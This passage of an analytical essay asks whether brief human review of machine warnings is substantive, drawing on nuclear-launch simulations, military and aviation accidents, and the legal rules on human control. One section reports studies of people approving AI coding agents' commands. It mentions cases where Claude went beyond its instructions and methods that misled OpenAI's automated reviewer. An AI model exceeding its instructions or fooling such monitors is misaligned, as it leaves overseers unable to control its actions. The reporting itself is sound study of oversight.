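Sharon Weiner, a political scientist at American University, and Moritz Kütt of the University of Hamburg have come closest to testing the president's decision itself. They built a virtual-reality simulation called the Nuclear Biscuit, after the card that carries the president's authorization codes. According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, where both were visiting researchers, they collected data from Princeton students and from policy professionals in Washington between September and December 2021. They ran one experiment and two "controlled observations," in which researchers watch how people behave in a fixed scenario. Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons, helped design and fund the project.

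In *'15 minutes to save the world'*, the journalist Borger (2021) describes trying the simulation. The player sits in the Oval Office with the television on and hears that the national security adviser is running late. A siren sounds, and a military officer leads the player to an elevator and then to an underground situation room. A voice in the headset reports that sensors have detected 299 missiles launched from Russia. The assessment, with high confidence, is that they are heading for the United States, most likely for the missile silos in the northwest, where they would kill about two million people. At the same time, another voice talks about evacuation by helicopter.

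A general then appears on a screen and points to a digital clock, which in Borger's case showed 12 minutes and 44 seconds. He warns that the country will lose all its land-based missiles if the player has not decided before the clock reaches zero. The officer lays three sheets of paper on the table.

| Option | Targets | Estimated Russian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | Missile silos and the main submarine and bomber bases | 5 to 15 million |
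| Full-scale | A larger attack on nuclear forces | 10 to 25 million |
| Widest | Also war industries and the Russian leadership | 30 to 45 million |

When Borger asked whether a cyberattack could have caused the warning, his aides said it was impossible to be sure, and the security adviser, who had arrived by then, recalled that the warning network had recently repelled one. Borger rejected all three options and instead ordered an attack on Russia's remaining weapons, to be carried out only once the first missiles had landed and someone had confirmed that the attack was real. This is close to the delayed orders that Phillips and Winnefeld propose. He then froze for the last few minutes, unable to think of anything else to do. The simulation ends with the launch codes on display, and the player never learns whether the attack was real.

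Kütt told Borger that the great majority of participants so far had chosen one of the three options and that very few had decided, as Borger did, not to respond. In *Inside the Nuclear Decision*, Riles summarizes a later podcast interview with Weiner and puts the share who launched at two-thirds. She adds that they often escalated the conflict, even when the simulation had warned them of uncertainty or a possible false alarm. Kütt was speaking while the study was still under way, which may explain why his description sounds higher than two-thirds. Neither account gives separate figures for students and professionals, or for each version of the scenario. The detailed evidence is in Weiner and Kütt's data set *Nuclear Biscuit* (2025), which consists of transcripts of play and of the interviews afterward. They asked the archive that holds it to delay its release until December 2025.

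Weiner told Borger that participants felt uncertain and wished they knew more, but "there was pressure to make a decision anyway". She thought some picked an option just to get the experience over with. According to Riles, Weiner also found that people fell back on learned phrases and institutional habits, and tried to protect military assets more than human lives.

Someone who picks an option to end the noise is choosing almost at random, but someone who launches because a general says the silos will be lost is following a script, and would probably launch on any warning that came with it. York's "preprogrammed President" describes this second person better than a coin toss does. The general's deadline also applied only to the silo missiles, so a player who let the clock run out would still have had the submarines.

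A launch rate of two-thirds doesn't show which of these descriptions is right. It rules out a rubber stamp in the strict sense, since about a third of participants did not launch. But those who held back were not necessarily better judges. Everyone given the same version of the scenario received the same warning, so whether an attack was under way can't explain why some launched and others didn't. Comparing launch rates between versions would show whether participants used the evidence. To take invented numbers, they did if 80 percent launched on a solid warning and 50 percent on a doubtful one, but not if 67 percent launched on both. Riles's remark that people launched "even when warned" fits either case.

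The figure could also mean either that each participant had a two-in-three chance of launching, or that two-thirds of participants would launch every time and the rest never would. The stable habits that Swaroop and colleagues observed make the second reading more plausible. If that is correct, the outcome of a false alarm depends mostly on who is president, and very little on how the president feels that night.

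Weiner and Kütt concluded that their results "call into question" whether any president would meet the basic expectations of rational decision making during an attack. They may well be right, but attributing this to time pressure would require a comparison with people who had hours to decide, and neither Borger nor Riles mentions such a group.

### The list of options

Some evidence suggests that people make bad decisions about nuclear weapons even when they are not under attack. Scientific American's *In Deciding to Launch a Nuclear Strike, Humans Are Shockingly Suggestible* summarizes a 2017 survey in which Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans about a nuclear strike on Iran that would save 20,000 American troops. About 56 percent approved if it would kill 100,000 Iranian civilians, and only slightly fewer, 48 percent, approved if it would kill two million.

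Paul Slovic, Daniel Post and colleagues later changed the list of choices. More respondents chose a strike killing 100,000 people when the list also included one killing two million than when the only alternative was no strike. The larger strike made the smaller one look moderate, which marketers call the decoy effect. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) argues more generally that biases familiar from supermarket shopping could affect leaders' decisions about nuclear war. The three sheets of paper in the Nuclear Biscuit present the same kind of list, and the smallest strike on it would kill five million people.

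Weiner tested the opposite change in a survey experiment. Presidents can always decline to launch, but their advisers might not point this out. When the list of options included "don't launch", more people chose not to launch, and many of them would otherwise have picked the option with the fewest deaths.

Weiner wants a rule requiring advisers to present not launching as prominently as the other options. This would take a few seconds and would probably prevent some mistaken launches, but it would not make a president any better at telling a real attack from a false alarm. The option would be presented the same way in both cases, so it should make a president less likely to approve a launch in either.

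The choices of the people surveyed were fairly predictable from the wording of the list, which fits neither the randomizer nor the rubber stamp very well. Whoever writes a president's options years in advance therefore has some influence over whether he launches at all.

### What a simulation leaves out

People who put on a headset to play the president in a nuclear crisis expect an attack, so they are probably readier to believe the warning than a real president would be in peacetime. A president whose phone rings at three in the morning has lived through hundreds of nights without an attack and might well suspect a mistake. The simulation may be more realistic for a president in the middle of a war.

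The laboratory studies have a similar problem. In both Swaroop's and Rastogi's experiments, the advice was wrong or second-best in about 40 percent of cases, so participants could learn within minutes to distrust it. Warning crews work with a system that correctly reports nothing nearly all the time but has been wrong every time it reported a missile attack. It isn't clear whether that experience would make them more or less trusting than the volunteers.

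Experiments also cannot simulate the fear that comes with real stakes. Higher stakes may make people more careful, but may also make them rely more on the machine. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants took longer when more depended on the answer, and there was weak evidence that they also tended to defer more to an AI that was wrong. Participants who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own correct answers, but they also rejected more good advice. Because participants chose how long to think, the longer times may partly reflect harder cases.

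The most important thing these experiments leave out is the chance to phone someone who has other information. Participants in the laboratory had all the information they would get on the screen in front of them, and Borger's aides could tell him only that they weren't sure. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command could check with NORAD. Experiments without such a call show how people judge when they have almost nothing to check, which is the situation the critics describe. They are much weaker evidence about crews who can ask someone else what is in the sky.

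## What happened in other systems with short deadlines

Outside the laboratory, sailors, air-defense crews, pilots, drivers and traders also have to respond to a machine before a deadline, and some of their mistakes have led to detailed inquiries. These cases differ in how much time the person had, what independent evidence was available, and what would have happened if nobody had acted.

### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

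On July 3, 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system, which combines a powerful radar with computers that track many targets at once, was working properly, but the crew misread what it showed.

According to the US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), seven minutes and five seconds passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Captain Will Rogers knew about the aircraft for roughly the last four of those minutes. General George Crist, who reviewed the inquiry as head of US Central Command, estimated that Rogers effectively had less than a minute to decide. Rogers was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, with one gun jammed and his ship heeled over in a hard turn at 30 knots.

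The Vincennes would not have fired if Rogers had done nothing. But after earlier attacks in the Gulf, the Navy had told captains they did not have to wait to be shot at, and the crew had labeled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". Its failure to answer radio warnings therefore made the threat seem more convincing. In June 1980, by contrast, missile-warning crews had doubted an alarm because their sensors detected nothing.

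The first mistake was misidentifying the aircraft. An operator queried its transponder, which replies automatically with a code, and received a military code that Iranian F-14 fighters had been using. The code probably came from a military plane on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. The operator had aimed his query at the airport, and the setting did not follow the aircraft unless he moved it by hand. The military code never appeared again. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner, but nobody pursued the suggestion.

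The second mistake is harder to explain. A petty officer reported several times that the aircraft was descending toward the ship, and was yelling by the end, although his own console showed it climbing steadily. A Navy medical team suggested that the cause was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject data that don't fit. The officer advising Rogers on air threats passed the report on without checking the display in front of him, which would have shown the true altitude at once. He later said he had no reason to doubt his men. Rogers relied on him, and the large screen they both used could not show altitude as it changed.

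Good evidence was therefore available, and reading it would have taken a second or two. The investigators' superiors disagreed about whether it would have mattered. Crist thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it, because the first such report came only 20 to 30 seconds before the decision and even a climbing aircraft could have attacked. If Crowe was right, the case looks worse for human review, because even a correct altitude would not have saved the airliner. However, Crowe was not neutral. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that he first told the public the plane was diving and outside its air corridor. The inquiry found that it was climbing and inside the corridor.

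Another American captain, Commander David Carlson of the frigate Sides, was tracking the same aircraft in the same few minutes and judged that it was no threat. The two ships had similar warning, but his was not in a gunfight. The comparison supports the fear that a crisis makes crews more likely to believe an alarm.

The Navy disciplined nobody. Crist had issued a letter of censure to the air-warfare officer, but the defense secretary, Frank Carlucci, had it withdrawn. Carlucci announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the Aegis displays, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

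In his 1990 post to the RISKS Digest, Clifford Johnson guessed that the Vincennes was one reason other contributors distrusted computerized warning. The inquiry's findings are weak evidence for that distrust, because the computer was right, but they do support Johnson's broader complaint about warnings that require an immediate decision to shoot. The Navy could study its recordings afterward and correct its displays, which might be impossible after a mistaken nuclear launch.

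### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the incidents. Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the 1970s.

Patriot has two modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly and a computer is much more likely to misidentify an object.

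The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on March 22 when a Patriot computer classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that every independent check failed. The plane's encrypted transponder did not answer the battery's query, probably because a power failure had disabled it without warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query that all coalition aircraft could answer. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery.

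This is close to the situation that critics of short deadlines describe, but the crew did not respond at random; they did what the computer indicated. The Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system, and their practice had concentrated on recognizing threats rather than false alarms. The British inquiry concluded that if the crew had delayed, the computer would probably have reclassified the plane as its flight path changed. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence because the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules.

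Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch, so they put the launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Soon afterward, interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only meant to prepare, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fired at once. Its missile found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F-18. The officer could have prevented the launch, but he had either forgotten about the automatic mode or never known about it, so he didn't realize that his order was a decision to fire.

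Both shootings also happened because coalition flights far outnumbered Iraqi missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, eight successfully and one probably so. Its two mistakes amounted to only about one in 20,000 coalition flights, but they made up 18 percent of its 11 engagements, a rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

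The Board recommended giving operators more control. The Air Force went further and took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defense. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for anyone to get that permission, so the change in effect removed Patriot from the war. The change did no harm only because Iraq fired no more missiles.

The Army also began teaching crews to question the computer's classifications, but it did not make training much longer. In later tests, similar mistakes occurred when events did not follow the script. Hawley now regards an automated system with a poorly trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of the written rules on human control.

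Patriot crews learn the result of a shot quickly, and commanders changed their procedures within days, which would not be possible after a nuclear launch. Operators can also abort a Patriot missile in flight, but they cannot abort a nuclear missile.

### AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call reported that the Israeli military had used an AI system called Lavender to mark tens of thousands of Gazans as suspected militants. According to the extract published by Longreads (2024), officers had general approval to adopt the system's lists and did not have to examine the intelligence behind them. One source said he spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. He also said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp".

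The Israeli military denied this. It said in a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024) that it used no AI system to identify terrorist operatives, that its information systems were "merely tools for analysts", and that analysts had orders to check each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) adds that Israel describes Lavender as simply a database. The military also told the Guardian that it strikes only military targets and operatives.

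The accounts conflict about what Lavender is, but only partly about the reviews, because officers can be ordered to check every target and still not do it. The sources in the +972 report are anonymous, as Fortune (2024) notes. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military opens its systems to them.

If the report is accurate, the check had almost no value as a review. It would catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but it would approve a civilian man as readily as a militant. A substantive check would require reading the underlying intelligence, which takes far longer than 20 seconds.

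The reported pace of 20 seconds per target came mostly from the length of the list, not from an incoming missile, though a particular strike may be urgent because the target might move. The Conversation cites an Israeli intelligence officer who said that having a person review every target was "not feasible at all". In an eight-hour shift, one officer could approve 1,440 targets at 20 seconds each, or review 16 at half an hour each. An army can make these reviews longer by approving fewer targets or assigning more reviewers, whereas the time available to intercept a missile is limited by when it will arrive.

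Targeting officers also differ from missile-warning crews, who soon learn whether they were right. Targeting officers handle many real cases, but after a bombing nobody may ever establish whether the dead man was a militant.

According to Agahi, the US military used AI in the 2026 war against Iran to analyze intelligence and identify possible targets, which greatly reduced the time needed for targeting. A strike on an elementary school in Minab on February 28 killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Agahi discusses the strike in relation to the danger of relying on AI assessments without checking the intelligence behind them. However, the strike is not usable evidence about hurried human review, because the use of AI in the campaign does not establish that AI selected the school or how long anyone spent reviewing the target. Outdated or mistaken intelligence can also produce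 a bad target without any AI.

### Collision warnings and Überlingen

Airline pilots get some of the shortest deadlines, and their rules require them to act without deliberating. Airliners carry a device called TCAS that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. If two planes are about to collide, their devices coordinate to tell one crew to climb and the other to descend. These instructions usually come 15 to 35 seconds before the planes would be closest, and pilots train to respond within about five seconds. On most aircraft TCAS only gives instructions, so the plane stays on course if the pilots do nothing.

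On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a cargo Boeing 757 collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on the two planes. According to the German accident investigation bureau's 2004 report, a controller in Zurich, who was working alone and busy with another flight, noticed the danger late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their automated collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb. The copilot pointed out the contradiction, but the captain followed the controller. The Boeing was also descending, as its own TCAS had instructed. The planes collided 36 seconds after the TCAS instructions.

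The Russian crew had two sources of information and no reliable way to choose between them in the time they had. The controller did not know what the devices had advised, and he told the crew that the other plane was on their right when it was on their left. The investigators found that international rules for such conflicts were incomplete and partly contradictory. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in much the same way. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, clarified that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller says otherwise.

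This rule makes the pilot close to a rubber stamp, but there are good reasons for it. The device gets its data directly from the other aircraft, so it usually has more information than the pilot. Its advice also works best if both crews follow it, because a pilot who uses independent judgment may turn into the path of one who obeys. And a false alarm does very little harm, since a plane that has climbed needlessly can come back down a minute later.

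Patriot crews also learned to trust their system, but for them, acting on a false alarm meant shooting someone down. The nuclear procedure most like a TCAS alert is the order for bomber crews to start their engines, not the order to launch. Pilots also regularly rehearse TCAS alerts in simulators, but presidents do not rehearse nuclear warnings this way.

### Drivers taking over from automated cars

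Some cars can drive themselves in limited conditions and signal the driver to take over when they reach those limits. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. The averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or looking away from the road. They responded faster in urgent situations and after an earlier takeover in the same experiment.

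These figures measure when drivers start to act, which can be well before they understand the situation. In a 2013 simulator experiment, Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with five seconds reacted sooner, but generally worse. When there was no emergency, drivers in a 2017 study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering.

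Regulators have responded partly by changing what happens if the driver does nothing. Under United Nations rules for automated lane-keeping, the car must normally keep driving for at least ten seconds after asking the driver to take over. If the driver still hasn't responded, it slows to a stop with its hazard lights on.

Cars that rely on the driver to notice a problem have no such protection. In 2024, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration reported on 467 crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and brakes but requires the driver to watch the road. In 211 of them, the car hit something in its path even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. These drivers could have checked the road independently by looking through the windshield. Hawley also saw in Patriot crews that people are bad at watching a machine that nearly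 always works, and he expects drivers of self-driving cars to struggle with sudden takeovers too.

Drivers constantly practice ordinary driving, and a mistaken tap on the brakes is usually harmless. A president has no similar routine, and doing nothing could have far worse consequences for him than stopping at the roadside has for a driver.

### Trading halts

Stock exchanges deal with short deadlines by pausing trading. After the crash of October 1987, American regulators introduced market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend trading after a steep fall. Under current rules, a 7 percent drop in the S&P 500 stops trading for 15 minutes unless it comes near the end of the day. The halt is automatic, so people only have to decide what to do when trading resumes.

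Even a very short pause can help. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report that the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published that September, the turning point came when an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in a major stock-index future for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers appeared, and the price began to recover soon after trading restarted. Five seconds is too short for anyone to investigate the cause, so the pause worked mainly by interrupting trades that were setting off other trades.

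Longer halts give people time to find out what is going on. American exchanges used the 15-minute halt four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended. But nobody could observe the same days without a halt, so this conclusion is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Trading halts worked much worse in China. In January 2016 it introduced a 15-minute halt after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. Both limits were reached on the first day and again three days later, when trading ended for the day within half an hour of opening. Regulators then suspended the system. One likely reason for the falls is that investors hurried to sell before a halt could trap them. People may act sooner when they expect a pause, and Ford fears a similar rush to put missiles back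 on alert in a crisis.

Exchanges can also cancel some clearly mistaken trades, and regulators can study each halt and adjust the thresholds, whereas a government facing a warhead in flight can delay only its own response.

### Approving what an AI agent does

AI agents that write software often have to ask the user's permission before running a command, such as one that deletes files or sends data elsewhere. The agent waits for as long as the user takes to decide. These agents are a useful comparison because any weakness in the user's review comes from something other than a deadline.

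Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its programming agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of permission requests. By August 2026 the rate was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem with OpenAI's agent, Codex, whose users approved commands they didn't fully understand or avoided the questions by giving the agent blanket permission.

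These rates alone do not prove carelessness, because most commands are harmless. The automated reviewer that OpenAI built to replace most human approvals accepts about 99 percent of requests.

Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid professional testers would catch a dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through a session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

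If ordinary users approve 97 percent of requests and testers approve 86.4 percent of dangerous ones, an approval is only about 1.1 times as likely for an ordinary request as for a dangerous one. This likelihood ratio is a rough estimate because the two figures come from different groups, but at that level the review barely distinguishes dangerous requests from ordinary ones.

The testers also added little to the automated check. They refused only six of the 116 commands it wrongly allowed, or about 5 percent. If their errors had been unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16. The commands that the check missed seem to have been harder for people as well.

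One reason for caution is that both companies sell agents that are more useful when they interrupt less. Another is that the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. In an earlier test, Anthropic's check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. The company said that switching to the check was arguably a step backward for someone who reviews every action carefully. Trębacz and colleagues found ways to mislead OpenAI's reviewer and warn against treating it as a guarantee.

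Developers have responded by asking people fewer questions. In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The software returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. In an illustration from OpenAI's internal use, 720 of 10,000 actions would have required approval under the old arrangement. The automated reviewer approved 713 of them, and the agent found a safer method for four of the other seven, which left three questions for a person.

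People seem to review better when the question is worth their attention. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes, compared with 3 percent of its individual requests. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, but the rejections show that users read plans and have opinions about them. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes a similar pattern, in which experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often, deciding for themselves when to look instead of waiting for its questions.

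Users of these agents get far more practice than warning crews, but nearly every request they approve turns out to be harmless, so they learn to say yes, whereas warning crews learn to say no from years of false alarms. Much of what a programming agent does is also reversible, although leaking a password or deleting a database may not be.

### Where people helped

The table leaves out Minab, because too little is established about how anyone reviewed that target.

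| Case | Time to decide | Independent evidence | If the person did nothing | Did the person help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | About 4 minutes, with under 1 at the end | Correct altitude on nearby consoles | The ship would not fire | No; the crew misread correct data |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | None that worked | The computer would probably have reclassified the plane | No |
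| Patriot and the F-18, 2003 | Unclear | Enough to stop the shot, according to an Army board | Launchers would stay on standby | No; an order set off the launch by accident |
| Gaza targeting, as +972 reported it | About 20 seconds, by choice | Raw intelligence that officers did not have to read | No strike on that target | Very little; Israel disputes the account |
| Überlingen, 2002 | 36 seconds | TCAS, which contradicted the controller | The other plane would still have descended | No; obeying TCAS would have been safer |
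| Driver takeover | Often 5 to 10 seconds | The view of the road | Some cars stop; others carry on | Often, if the driver was paying attention |
| Trading halts | 5 seconds to 15 minutes | News and other traders' offers | Trading resumes automatically | Probably in the US; not in China in 2016 |
| Commands from AI agents | No limit | The user's knowledge of the project | The agent waits | Rarely; testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands |
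| Plans from AI agents | No limit | The user's knowledge of what he or she wants | The agent waits | Probably; users reject 39% |

The time available explains less of the last column than one might expect. Users approved most of the dangerous commands even with no deadline, and pilots with half a minute do well by following a rule. People still need some minimum amount of time, and the Tornado's crew might have lived if the battery had waited a little longer to fire. But on the Vincennes, another minute would have helped only if someone had used it to check the aircraft's altitude.

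The people who did help usually had information that the machine lacked, and a reason to use it at that moment. A driver who is watching the road can see the stopped truck, and a user who reads a plan knows what he wanted. In June 1980, American warning crews compared the alarm with data straight from the sensors. The Tornado's crew had nothing to compare. The officers on the Vincennes had the evidence available but had stopped looking for it, because they already believed they knew what the aircraft was.

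Having a safe way to respond to doubt also made a difference. A driver can brake and an exchange can pause trading, and little is lost if the danger turns out to be imaginary. Captain Rogers thought he might lose his ship if he waited, and a president who means to launch on warning is in a similar position.

Like Rogers, the president would also not be reading the sensors himself. Rogers acted on a spoken summary from an officer he trusted, who was repeating what someone else had shouted. Admiral Crowe recommended afterward that a senior officer confirm any important report, such as a change in altitude, especially when it arrives just as the captain is about to fire. A president could similarly ask the general on the line which sensors have detected the missiles, and whether the general has seen the data or only heard about it.

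## How to tell whether a human review is substantive

A person's approval may mean very little, even without time pressure. Philosophers and lawmakers have tried to define what separates a real review from a nominal one. Testers can also measure the difference by giving reviewers cases with known answers.

### Tracking and tracing

The most developed philosophical test comes from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). It starts from John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this theory to people acting through machines and arrives at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing.

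Tracking means that the whole system, people included, responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts those reasons depend on. If the facts had been different in a way that mattered, the system would have acted differently. One example of a system that fails this test is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting snow, which appeared in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

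In missile warning, tracking requires that the system would approve a response if an attack were real and refuse if it were not. The approval rates in these two cases, h1 and h0, measure how well the system meets this requirement. A crew that dismisses every alarm has a perfect record so far because every alarm has been false, just as the classifier had a perfect record while every wolf stood in snow. The crew's record therefore doesn't show whether it would approve a response to a real attack.

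Because tracking concerns the whole system, a system could pass even if its human reviewer only rubber-stamped the computer's output. If the sensors and the computer were almost never wrong, the outcome would depend on the truth even though the reviewer contributed nothing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of result. They reject Peter Asaro's view that somebody must make a decision close in time to each attack, and think that good design and planning could be enough. A two-minute review matters for tracking only if the computer makes mistakes that a reviewer could catch, as missile-warning computers have.

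Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may hold them responsible for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case because no one person meets both requirements.

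The American nuclear warning system has a similar weakness. The crews know the equipment, but their job ends with an assessment. The president is responsible for deciding whether to launch but doesn't take part in the regular exercises. Training the president beforehand would help, but a few more minutes during the alarm would not help much.

Tracing responsibility can also lead past the reviewer to someone else. Van den Hoven argues that pilots should check before a flight that their equipment will let them do their duty, and that designers must make such a check possible. On this view, the fictional sergeant at Buckley is less to blame for a bad report than the people who took away his raw data. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also cite a thought experiment in which a captain orders a man named Jim to pick one prisoner to be shot and threatens to have all of them shot if he refuses. The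 philosopher Frances Kamm holds the captain responsible because he set up the choice. Officials who keep a president's deadline short are in a similar position to the captain, although a president, unlike Jim, could have changed the arrangement before the alarm.

Passing both tests doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is still in control of it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) describes the purpose of such conditions as preventing situations in which nobody is responsible. A government could ensure that someone is responsible and still have a review that catches very few false alarms.

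### What the rules require

The main legal and policy texts on human control set no minimum time for a review.

| Text | What it asks for | Status | What it provides about time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Appropriate human judgment over the use of force | Internal Pentagon rule | Easier approval for some defenses against time-critical attacks |
| US defense authorization act for 2025 | Human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions | Statement of policy in law | Nothing |
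| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political statement | Nothing |
| Weapons-convention experts' report, September 2026 | Control and human judgment over autonomous weapons | Agreed by consensus, not binding | Earlier drafts limited how long a weapon may operate |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight of high-risk AI | Law, but application postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | Nothing specific |
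| EU data-protection law, Article 22 | Limits on decisions made solely by automated means | Applied since 2018 | Nothing |

Directive 3000.09, which governs autonomous weapons, requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this approval if an operator supervises them, so here a short deadline is a reason to require less of the human. The operator must still be able to stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage. This implies a minimum time, but the directive doesn't specify one.

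Congress declared in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision itself. Neither statement defines a good decision, so a president who approved whatever the screen showed would still have performed a human action and arguably have had control.

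Daryl Kimball, in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), adds that faster AI may weaken human oversight of nuclear plans as well as nuclear decisions. If so, a president could not rely on careful advance planning to make up for a hurried review. Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that countries need to turn the broad principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards.

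In December 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/62, which arranged consultations in New York on autonomous weapons. In late 2025, it passed a resolution calling for human control in nuclear command systems that use AI, though the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither resolution binds governments.

The most detailed international talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, and concern autonomous weapons rather than nuclear warning. A group of government experts there repeatedly revised a draft, and the December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under this version, states would limit how long and over what area a weapon could operate by itself, make sure people could deactivate it in time, and reduce automation bias.

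That draft applied only to weapons that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention in those tasks, so it would seem to exclude a weapon whose operator approved every target after a two-second glance. A draft from July 2024 had also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input". The campaign group Article 36 supported those words in *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) as a way to avoid loopholes, but they were gone by December 2025.

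The experts made further changes in their final week. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged them to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but the report uses "control and human judgment". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control. The chairman also replaced a duty to ensure that people understand these weapons with a duty to ensure that people can understand them. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), he explained that understanding is difficult to ensure. A government could therefore meet the new duty by providing a clear manual, even if the operator has never read it.

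The group adopted its report by consensus on September 4, 2026, but its members read it differently. Türkiye stated that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia said it wants each government to choose its own forms of control, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. In November the convention's members agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

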